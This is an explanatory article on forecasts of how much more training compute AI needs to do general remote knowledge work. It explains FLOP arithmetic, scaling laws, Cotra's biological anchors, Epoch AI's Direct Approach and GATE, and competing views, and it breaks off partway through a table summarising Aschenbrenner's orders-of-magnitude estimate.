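# How much more training compute AI needs before it can do general knowledge work

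## What the question asks and how scale is measured

Large language models are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have improved them largely by training each new model with far more computation than the last, and the best models now write software and prove theorems. But an employer still cannot give one the job of a remote bookkeeper or analyst and leave it to work on its own. Informed people's estimates of how much more training computation would close that gap differ by many powers of ten.

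Some forecasters calculate that training compute must still grow by many powers of ten. Others expect a few more increases the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to be enough. A third group thinks current models are nearly capable already, and that most of the remaining work is giving them the right tools, access and instructions. Still other researchers doubt that the answer is an amount of compute at all, because they think models lack judgement and the ability to learn on the job, and that more of the current kind of training won't provide either.

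Part of this disagreement is real, and part arises because "able to do office work" and "more scale" can each mean several things.

### Tasks, jobs and prices

A general knowledge-work agent is an AI system that can do every part of most computer-based jobs to an employer's standard with ordinary supervision. A drop-in remote worker is a general knowledge-work agent that a firm can also bring in as it would a remote employee, without reorganizing the work to suit it.

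Forecasters often conflate three widely separated thresholds: doing most of the tasks in a job, doing the whole job, and doing every remote job more cheaply than people do. An accounts clerk, for example, spends most of the week entering invoices, matching them to orders and answering suppliers' emails. A model that does these things well does most of the clerk's tasks. To do the whole job, it must also detect that one supplier has billed twice under two names, use what it learned last year about the warehouse's late sign-offs in December, and identify whom to ask before paying. Until then, the firm still employs a clerk, who may work faster with the model's help.

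Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the growth of AI, has roughly estimated how many tasks, and how many whole occupations, can be done remotely. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations by whether a person could do them entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. About 34% of tasks qualified, but only 13% of occupations had all of their five most important tasks in that group, and only 18% had all of their top three. An AI that could do every remote task would therefore still leave at least one important task to a person in most occupations. The economists Dingel and Neiman had earlier estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Epoch AI thinks its figures are lower probably because Dingel and Neiman were asking what people could do during a pandemic, when a video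 call was an acceptable substitute for a clinic visit.

People who think current models are nearly sufficient may have tasks in mind, while those who think they are far off may have whole jobs in mind, so both may be right. Even the best current models miss the whole-job standard in at least one demanding setting. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test on Epoch's own work in which none of six models performed as Epoch expects an employee to.

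Price matters most at the third threshold. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, a 2022 blog post, Boaz distinguished between building a system that can replace many workers and deploying such systems at large scale. He pointed out that a system costing $1,000 an hour to run would be unlikely to replace people at scale. He roughly estimated that a model with ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour. That estimate is now outdated. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. Boaz's distinction still applies, because a system can be good enough for a job but too expensive to use. More training compute does not necessarily solve that problem, since larger models also cost more to run.

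### Operations, powers of ten and generations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. A FLOP count measures how much work the computer does, not how fast it does it.

For language models there is a convenient rule, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. So training costs about six operations per parameter per token:

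training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute climbs steeply under this rule because developers get the most from a larger model by training it on proportionally more text. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, takes 100 times the compute.

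An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100. A generation is the step from one major model to the next, which has historically meant about 100 times more training compute. OpenAI followed this pattern knowingly. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes one of the model's developers on the habit of treating "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment".

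| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 10²¹ | rough estimate |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ | calculated from its published size and data |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | estimate from secondhand reports |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Largest possible runs, late 2026 | perhaps 5 × 10²⁷ | extrapolation |

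The figures in the lower rows are uncertain. OpenAI did not publish the compute used to train GPT-4, and Epoch AI classes its own estimate as speculative, which means it could be too high or too low by a factor of 30. Within that range, GPT-4 could have used only about twice as much compute as GPT-3, or more than Grok 4 did. The true figure is much more likely to be near the middle than at either end, but a forecaster who counts orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 may be starting from a baseline that is itself wrong by an order of magnitude.

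Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for filling gaps in a database but useless for measuring how much ability improves with compute, because they are themselves derived from ability. In its documentation, Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude them from any such analysis.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but the summary is out of date. The largest data centre it mentions has the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1.5 million. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the peak. At 40%, all of Colossus 2 running for three months would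 perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating from Grok 4's training compute in mid-2025 at the usual rate of growth gives nearly the same number. These estimates don't prove that anyone has done a run of that size, but they suggest that a developer could by late 2026 if it used a whole site to train one model.

The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. At that rate, a 100-fold increase takes just under three years and a million-fold increase takes about eight and a half. But training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and would multiply more than 40,000 times over eight and a half years if that continued. A forecaster who thinks general knowledge work requires another million-fold increase in raw compute is in effect predicting that buying more chips won't be enough.

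Model names no longer indicate size. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the old pattern, or about a million times the compute used to train GPT-2. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. That comparison covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 if the experiments leading up to it are included, since OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

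### Three things that "scaling" can mean

GPT-5 could be a better model on a smaller run because developers now have three places to spend computation.

Training begins with pretraining, which used to account for nearly all training compute. In this stage, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how its attempts score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant among the things models learn at this stage. (Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude.) Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model. A model can use more of it by writing out a long chain of reasoning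 before answering, or by trying a problem many times.

Inference for a single task takes far less compute than training. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹² operations to produce one, so an agent that writes a million tokens during an assignment uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Ten million such assignments would match the estimated training compute of GPT-4. But a firm pays for training once, through the price of the service, and for inference on every assignment, so extra "thinking" can raise both a model's ability and its hourly cost.

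Experts disagree about which of the three matters most. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) interprets OpenAI's own figures as implying that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. Both views fit Raschka's account in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), in which pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and files) lets it put the knowledge to use.

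Epoch AI notes in its study of whether progress has sped up that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute all arrived within the same few months, so their contributions are hard to separate. A claim that "scaling has stalled" or "scaling still works" therefore means little unless the speaker says which kind of scaling they mean. The distinction also matters for forecasts, because a training requirement is the amount of training compute that a forecaster thinks a given ability needs, and it leaves out inference.

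### Effective compute

Researchers also find training methods that reach the same result with less arithmetic. Effective compute accounts for this by measuring how much compute an older method would have needed to produce an equally good model. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much hardware computation as before, and better algorithms make each operation worth ten of the old ones. The old method would have needed 10 × 10 = 100 times the compute to match the new model, so effective compute has grown by two orders of magnitude while hardware computation has grown by one.

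In practice, a company has to work backwards from a model's performance to its effective compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the likely method with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It then uses the curve it drew for its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the 2026 model, and gets 10²⁶ FLOP. The new methods are therefore about three times as efficient, and effective compute has grown tenfold in the year.

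*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three similar estimates of how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a gain of a little under three times a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at around three times a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four. Multiplying a threefold gain by the fivefold yearly growth in training compute gives about 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute. At that pace a million-fold increase takes roughly five years, against eight and a half on hardware alone. Two forecasters who both say "six orders of magnitude" can therefore differ by more than three years on timing if one means raw compute and the other means effective compute.

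The multiplication is slightly too simple, though, because the savings from a better algorithm may depend on the size of the training run. Davidson gives a hypothetical example using a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. It might save about 10% on a small run but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If real methods behave this way, some apparent progress in algorithms depends on hardware growth and would shrink without it.

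### The scaling law

The best-established effect of using ten times the compute is on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth, and the score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, 0.5 scores about 0.7, and 0.01 scores about 4.6. The loss is the average of these scores over a long stretch of text, so lower is better.

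Loss falls predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute, and the fall follows a power law, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains. For compute, one common way of writing the law is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is not fully predictable. A is a constant that sets the size of the remaining, reducible loss and depends on the data and the training method. The exponent a sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

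If a is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times the compute multiplies it by about 0.71, a cut of about 29%. If E is 0.5 and the reducible part starts at 1.0, the total loss falls from 1.5 to 1.39 with ten times the compute and to 1.21 with a thousand times. Halving the reducible part would take about a million times the compute.

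These returns are small and very sensitive to the exponent. With a = 0.15, ten times the compute would give the same 29% reduction in loss that takes 1,000 times the compute with a = 0.05. The law also assumes that the training method stays the same as compute grows, but developers keep changing theirs. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

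Loss is not a direct measure of ability at work. It is an average over all tokens, most of them routine, while a single wrong digit can make a month's accounts wrong. It also excludes anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (a single score that combines many benchmarks). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

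A small improvement in prediction can also produce a large improvement at work. Boaz raised the case of a model that is right 95% of the time and has to get through a conversation of 20 steps or more. If each step depends on the one before and nobody corrects the errors, the model finishes 20 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy, it does so about 82% of the time. A gain of four percentage points, which might look small on a chart of loss, would more than double the share of assignments completed correctly. In real work, people and models catch some of their own mistakes, which raises the success rate, but a job takes far more than 20 steps, which lowers it. Forecasting from training compute whether a model can do a job therefore requires a second assumption, beyond the scaling law, about how prediction turns into finished work.

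## Estimates that put the requirement many orders of magnitude away

Forecasters have gone from the scaling law to a training requirement for office work by using the human brain, the point at which readers could no longer tell a model's writing from a person's, or the record of how much compute past abilities took. Many of their estimates fall between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest training run with a published compute estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

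### Cotra's biological anchors

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, compared computers with brains and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) instead asked how much compute it would take to train a model with a brain's abilities.

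Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. One way to do that is to automate a wide range of jobs. Cotra thought a model that did so would have to be "a relatively close substitute for an arbitrary human" and learn new skills on the job as efficiently as people do. This standard is close to that of a drop-in remote worker but probably more demanding, because an AI could fill most office jobs without speeding up growth tenfold.

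For four of her six anchors, Cotra calculates the requirement with one formula:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much material as a person would in one second (three or four words, for a reader). H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. K·P^α is the number of such trials that training needs, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra estimated K and α from existing models.

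Cotra's central estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She allowed a model ten times as many, because human designs are probably cruder than nature's, so F is 10¹⁶. At the usual ratio of operations to parameters, such a model has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, training takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ trials, or roughly two per parameter. If each trial lasts nine hours, H is about 32,000 seconds and the product is 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used ranges instead of single values and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for this case.

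H was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word learns at once whether it was right. A model that runs a sales campaign might not find out for months, and the developer pays to run it for all that time to get one data point. Going from feedback after a second to feedback after a year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million. (Effective horizon length is a property of training. It is not the same as a model's time horizon, the length of task a finished model can complete.)

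Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly models learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. She doubted that researchers could hand-design a learning method as efficient as a person's. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to be a good learner, as evolution did with animals, whose fitness depended on how they fared over lifetimes of months or years.

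But she also listed ways training could need less compute. People can reward actions that look likely to help later, as parents do when they reward children for doing homework. A model can build a long chain of reasoning from short steps it has learned separately, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 played strongly in matches of about 20 minutes, although its training horizon was about two minutes.

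Cotra gave each anchor a weight, her probability that it best describes the real requirement:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | about 1,000 times the operations a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | brain-scale model, feedback after about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | brain-scale operations, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
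| Neural network, medium horizon | brain-scale model, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | brain-scale model, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | all the operations in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that even evolution's total would be too little.

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. The lifetime anchor starts with a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, for a total of 10²⁴. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because models already needed far more experience than a person gets. She then lowered the probability she gave to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since one of them would probably have built such a model if that much were enough. For the evolution anchor, she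 multiplied 10²¹ animals, each with a nervous system like a small worm's, by 10⁴ operations a second and 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ operations. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that this leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment, so 10⁴¹ may be too low for an upper bound.

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude. The weighted mixture has a median of about 10³⁵, but that figure depends heavily on the weights, which are judgements. The same formula gives 10³¹ if one assumes that short feedback is enough, and 10³⁸ if one assumes that a model must practise over whole years. Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" when she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*. All of them assume the algorithms of 2020.

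### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed a way to estimate the requirement without using the brain as a reference. They reasoned that if a model can write a scientific paper that an expert cannot tell from a real one, it can probably do the thinking that goes into such a paper. They therefore needed to estimate how low the model's loss must fall before a text that long would pass as real. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach and built a forecasting model around it.

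The link to compute comes from the reducible part of the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones. On average, each token gives a perfect judge an amount of evidence about equal to the reducible loss on whether a person or the model wrote the text. If the reducible loss halves, the judge needs twice as much text. Human judges need more text than a perfect judge. Epoch AI asked its own staff to guess how much more, and the median guess was about 53 times as many tokens.

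A worked example with the central values shows how a requirement comes out. Epoch AI's range for the length of text that must pass has its middle at about 21,000 tokens. Fooling a person for 21,000 tokens is as hard as fooling a perfect judge for about 400. To be 90% sure, that judge needs about 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9), so the reducible loss must fall to about 2.2 ÷ 400, or 0.0055 per token. Epoch AI used a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

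L = E + A·N^(−0.34) + B·D^(−0.28)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer divides compute optimally between them, the reducible loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15 and reaches 0.0055 at about 10³⁴ FLOP.

That answer is extremely sensitive to the inputs. With an exponent of 0.15, doubling the length of text that must pass raises the requirement about 90-fold. Epoch AI's 80% range for that length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. That range alone moves the answer by about 13 orders of magnitude, as much as the whole spread of Cotra's anchors. The method still depends on a guess, though about readers instead of biology.

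Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound because imitating human text perfectly is only one way to automate reasoning, and developers may find another that needs less compute. A model could keep accurate accounts well before its writing became indistinguishable from an accountant's. Epoch AI thinks the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that text prediction remains the main approach. To correct for this, it multiplied the number of orders of magnitude by which each estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP by five-sevenths, which lowers an estimate of 10³⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10³¹. The bound could also be too low for office work, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their scaling law to internet text, and much of what a clerk knows about a firm is never written down.

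Epoch AI's model estimates that transformative AI would require a large amount of training compute with 2023 algorithms. Under its assumptions about growth in spending, chips and software, the median arrival year was still 2029, though one simulation in ten gave 2084 or later. Epoch AI warned readers not to take these outputs as its authors' overall view.

### Later estimates that also start from the brain

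Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which growing effective compute lets AI automate more of the tasks people do, and the extra output pays for more compute. Users set the training compute needed to automate every task, which defaults to 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. In the model, AI automates many tasks before reaching that threshold, so AI that can do office work could arrive well below 10^36.5 FLOP.

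GATE doesn't independently confirm Cotra's estimate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* points out that both GATE and an earlier model by Tom Davidson, whose median was 10³⁶, based their requirements on her method. GATE measures software efficiency from the start of 2025, whereas Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, a requirement carried over unchanged from 2020 is about 240 times too high for 2025 algorithms.

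Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. Over 32 years, that comes to about 10²⁹ or 10³⁰ operations, compared with her 10²⁴. But they're concerned mainly with the cost of running the AI. They give a 16% chance that AI equivalent to one person will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043. They multiply this by nine other probabilities, including those of inventing suitable algorithms and avoiding wars, to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by that year.

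Their bar also includes cheap, capable robots, which an office worker doesn't need. Dropping that step raises their overall probability only to about 0.7%, so it matters more whether the brain is a good guide to how much computation an AI needs to run. It doesn't seem to be for the work current models can already do. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, a millionth of the pair's lower figure for the brain. The pair were 80% confident that their estimate was within four orders of magnitude either way, and here it is off by six.

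### From a gap to a number of years

To convert one of these requirements into years, a forecaster needs a starting point, a growth rate and a correction for algorithmic progress. The starting point here is Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports, based on Epoch AI's data, that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude. This is lower than the 15-fold rate given earlier because the post puts growth in training compute at 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

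Cotra's medium-horizon estimate puts the requirement at 3 × 10³⁴ operations, assuming 2020 algorithms. Algorithms improved about threefold a year over the next five years, so an operation in 2025 was worth about 240 in 2020, and Grok 4's training run was worth about 1.2 × 10²⁹. That is short of the requirement by a factor of 250,000, or 5.4 orders of magnitude. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the gap would close in 5.2 years, in late 2030.

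The table repeats the calculation for other requirements. Its last column uses Cotra's 2020 assumption that effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

| Requirement | FLOP | Algorithms of | Gap from Grok 4 (orders of magnitude) | Years at 10.7-fold | Years at 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, short horizon | 10³¹ | 2020 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Direct Approach, worked example after correction | 3 × 10³¹ | 2023 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
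| Biological anchors, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2020 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Biological anchors, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2020 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 16 |
| GATE, low | 10³³ | 2025 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 11 |
| GATE, central | 10^36.5 | 2025 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 18 |
| GATE, high | 10⁴¹ | 2025 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 26 |

Adjusting for algorithmic progress changes the ranking. GATE's low estimate is smaller than Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, but it is further away because it assumes the more efficient algorithms of 2025. With the same adjustment, Grok 4 had already passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ operations without transforming the economy, which is evidence against that anchor.

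Forecast dates depend as much on assumed growth rates as on the compute requirement. Cotra's model gave a median date of around 2050, mostly because she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the rate turned out to be about 200%. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she based her estimate mainly on a single study of image classifiers and acknowledged that she had spent less time on it than on any other input. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

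The later dates in the 10.7-fold column are the least reliable, because nobody knows whether growth can continue at that rate for so long. Nine and a half years of it would require a physical training run about 200,000 times the size of Grok 4's and algorithms about 35,000 times as efficient as those of 2025. GATE's own default settings cap the gain in algorithmic efficiency at 10,000-fold. With that cap, reaching 10^36.5 would require a run more than 600,000 times the size of Grok 4's. A requirement that high probably means either a long wait or a different way of building AI.

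### Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from past abilities

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion without using a brain or a reader as a benchmark. Both worked on forecasts at Epoch AI and then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They made their argument in April 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. One of them expected that around 2045 AI would be able to do everything remote workers do, and the other expected this somewhat sooner.

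They said the compute used for the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the previous decade or so. In that time AI had gained a few big abilities: playing complex games, using language, and then abstract reasoning, with coding and perhaps mathematics. That is about one for every three orders of magnitude. They estimated that compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before AI took up a substantial share of world output.

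At that rate, the remaining growth in compute is enough for one more big ability. The pair didn't say how many are missing, but they suggested several candidates: staying coherent over very long periods, acting independently, and understanding images and other media as fully as people do. If all three are missing and each needs the same proportional increase in compute as the earlier ones did, the requirement is roughly 10³⁶ FLOP, nine orders of magnitude above the models of 2025. That is within about an order of magnitude of Cotra's median, though the two figures are based on algorithms from different years.

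Dwarkesh Patel, the host, objected that recent abilities had needed little extra compute. Turning a text predictor into ChatGPT took perhaps 1% more, and reasoning seemed to have taken a similarly small share, so he asked why independent action should be different. His guests answered that the last step looks easy only because so much was already in place. In 2015, a team that wanted a reasoning model would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of tokens of text and many methods that nobody had invented. They also thought that more optimistic forecasters underestimate how much a job involves. They expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but no job consists only of booking flights.

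The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the arithmetic. If each ability needed several new methods as well as more compute, the three orders of magnitude may only be how much compute grew while researchers were inventing those methods. The sample is also tiny, and the result depends on how one counts abilities. Counting coding and mathematics separately from reasoning would give one ability for every two orders of magnitude.

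Events since then also count against the rate. The largest feasible run has grown by perhaps one order of magnitude since mid-2025, yet models have become much better at staying on course. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will succeed about half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years, where the results are easy to check and few new ideas are needed. For a 90% success rate, it predicts a task length of only hours or days.

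Erdil and Besiroglu anticipated part of this. They discounted skill at the strategy game StarCraft because it is one narrow environment, and wanted to see competence over long periods outside particular kinds of software. They suggested testing whether a model could learn a newly released video game that nobody had written about online. In early 2025 a Claude model playing Pokémon Red got stuck in one cave for 48 hours, although it could have told a human player how to get out.

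Cotra had estimated the compute needed for a very similar task, learning to pick up unfamiliar games as fast as a person. Her formula gave about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took. Developers have since trained models with well over that amount, and the ability has not emerged as a by-product. Her formula assumes that the developer trains the model on this very problem, with feedback after each hour of play, so this isn't a fair test of it. But it suggests that the kind of training matters as well as the amount.

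### Arguments that the requirement is much smaller

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now works on the AI Futures model, thought Cotra's anchors put too much weight on very large numbers. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (OOM stands for order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) imagines that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match. Developers who actually used 10²³ FLOP on a model could have used 10³⁵, about Cotra's median, but with only the ideas of 2020. Kokotajlo asks whether they would have built transformative AI within five years.

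Kokotajlo sketched five projects that would fit the budget. One is a brain-sized game player trained on all 30,000 games in an online store and on the text of the internet. Another is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters that calls copies of itself to divide up large jobs. The others are a simulated world in which intelligence evolves, a search through simulated brains, and automated engineering design on a huge scale. He put the chance that at least one project would succeed at 90%, whereas Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. He calculated that even 80% would bring her median date forward by about ten years.

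The thought experiment makes a vague disagreement precise but doesn't settle it. Kokotajlo describes each project's inputs in detail but says much less about why it would produce a capable worker. The evolution project, for instance, has a millionth of the compute that Cotra estimated for evolution itself, and Kokotajlo could only suggest shortcuts that might make up the difference. After hearing objections, including that the scaling laws might break down, he lowered his estimate from 90% to 80%.

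Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues for far smaller requirements than any of these. Cotra herself estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the time the person reaches peak ability, about a twentieth of what GPT-4's training took. The brain therefore shows that some learning method can produce a competent worker with hardware that companies already own. On this view, AI lacks the right learning method, and multiplying the compute of today's methods gives little indication of when someone will find it.

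Cotra has answered such arguments by saying that machine learning has shown no sign of this efficiency. GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of reading, and DeepMind's StarCraft player trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. People may also inherit a good deal from evolution, such as a feel for faces, language and physical objects. These points make it unlikely that ordinary training will soon match a child's efficiency, but they don't rule out a new method that would. If Byrnes is right, a compute forecast can be wrong by ten orders of magnitude even if every trend it relies on continues.

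A reader's comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision, argues more modestly for a lower figure. An animal can get more experience only by living longer or taking in more at once, so evolution favored large brains that learn from little data, whereas a developer can add more data. The best model for a given budget may therefore be much smaller than a brain and be trained on far more text. Such a model uses fewer operations per token but needs many more tokens, so total compute falls by less than model size.

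The work models now do is stronger evidence, and it favours Cotra's short-horizon case. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra's framework implied in 2020 that the best models should be only somewhat more capable than bees, and her model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance by 2030. Six years later, models carry out software projects that take people days. They learned from pretraining and from reinforcement learning on tasks they could finish, so skills learned from quick feedback have carried over to long tasks.

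*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* interprets the same progress differently, arguing that the anchor based on seconds must be wrong because models can already do tasks lasting hours and have not transformed the economy. But this equates the length of a finished task with the length of feedback in training. A model can learn from quick feedback, complete long tasks and still fall short of transformative AI because it needs more compute or lacks something that compute doesn't supply.

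This makes the large estimates less useful for predicting when AI could do office work, since so many of the tasks involved have come within reach of models trained with 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP. It doesn't strictly refute the estimates, because they are for AI that can do nearly all work or multiply economic growth.

Several of the forecasters have since changed their estimates or methods. In 2022, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040, and she later gave 2031 or 2032 for a less demanding milestone. Epoch AI lowered the Direct Approach's requirement in July 2023, when it added the correction for the soft upper bound. Kokotajlo's group no longer bases its forecasts on biology. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the group's original model sets the effective compute required for an automated coder from the lengths of coding tasks that models can complete. The update defines an automated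 coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

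## The forecast that a few more generations would be enough

"Drop-in remote worker" became a common name for the goal after June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used it in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected AI to overtake college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 it would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He added up the orders of magnitude of compute behind the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and asked how soon developers could add as many again, rather than deriving a requirement from the brain or from human readers.

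### The sum

The essay's opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, starts with physical compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude more. Over a longer period, the training compute of leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner thought two more orders of magnitude were very likely by the end of 2027, on a chip cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought three were plausible, on a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

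Algorithmic efficiency had also improved by about half an order of magnitude a year. The best evidence came from image classifiers between 2012 and 2021. For language models he had to rely on rougher signs, such as prices. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, although it was far more capable.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
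| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
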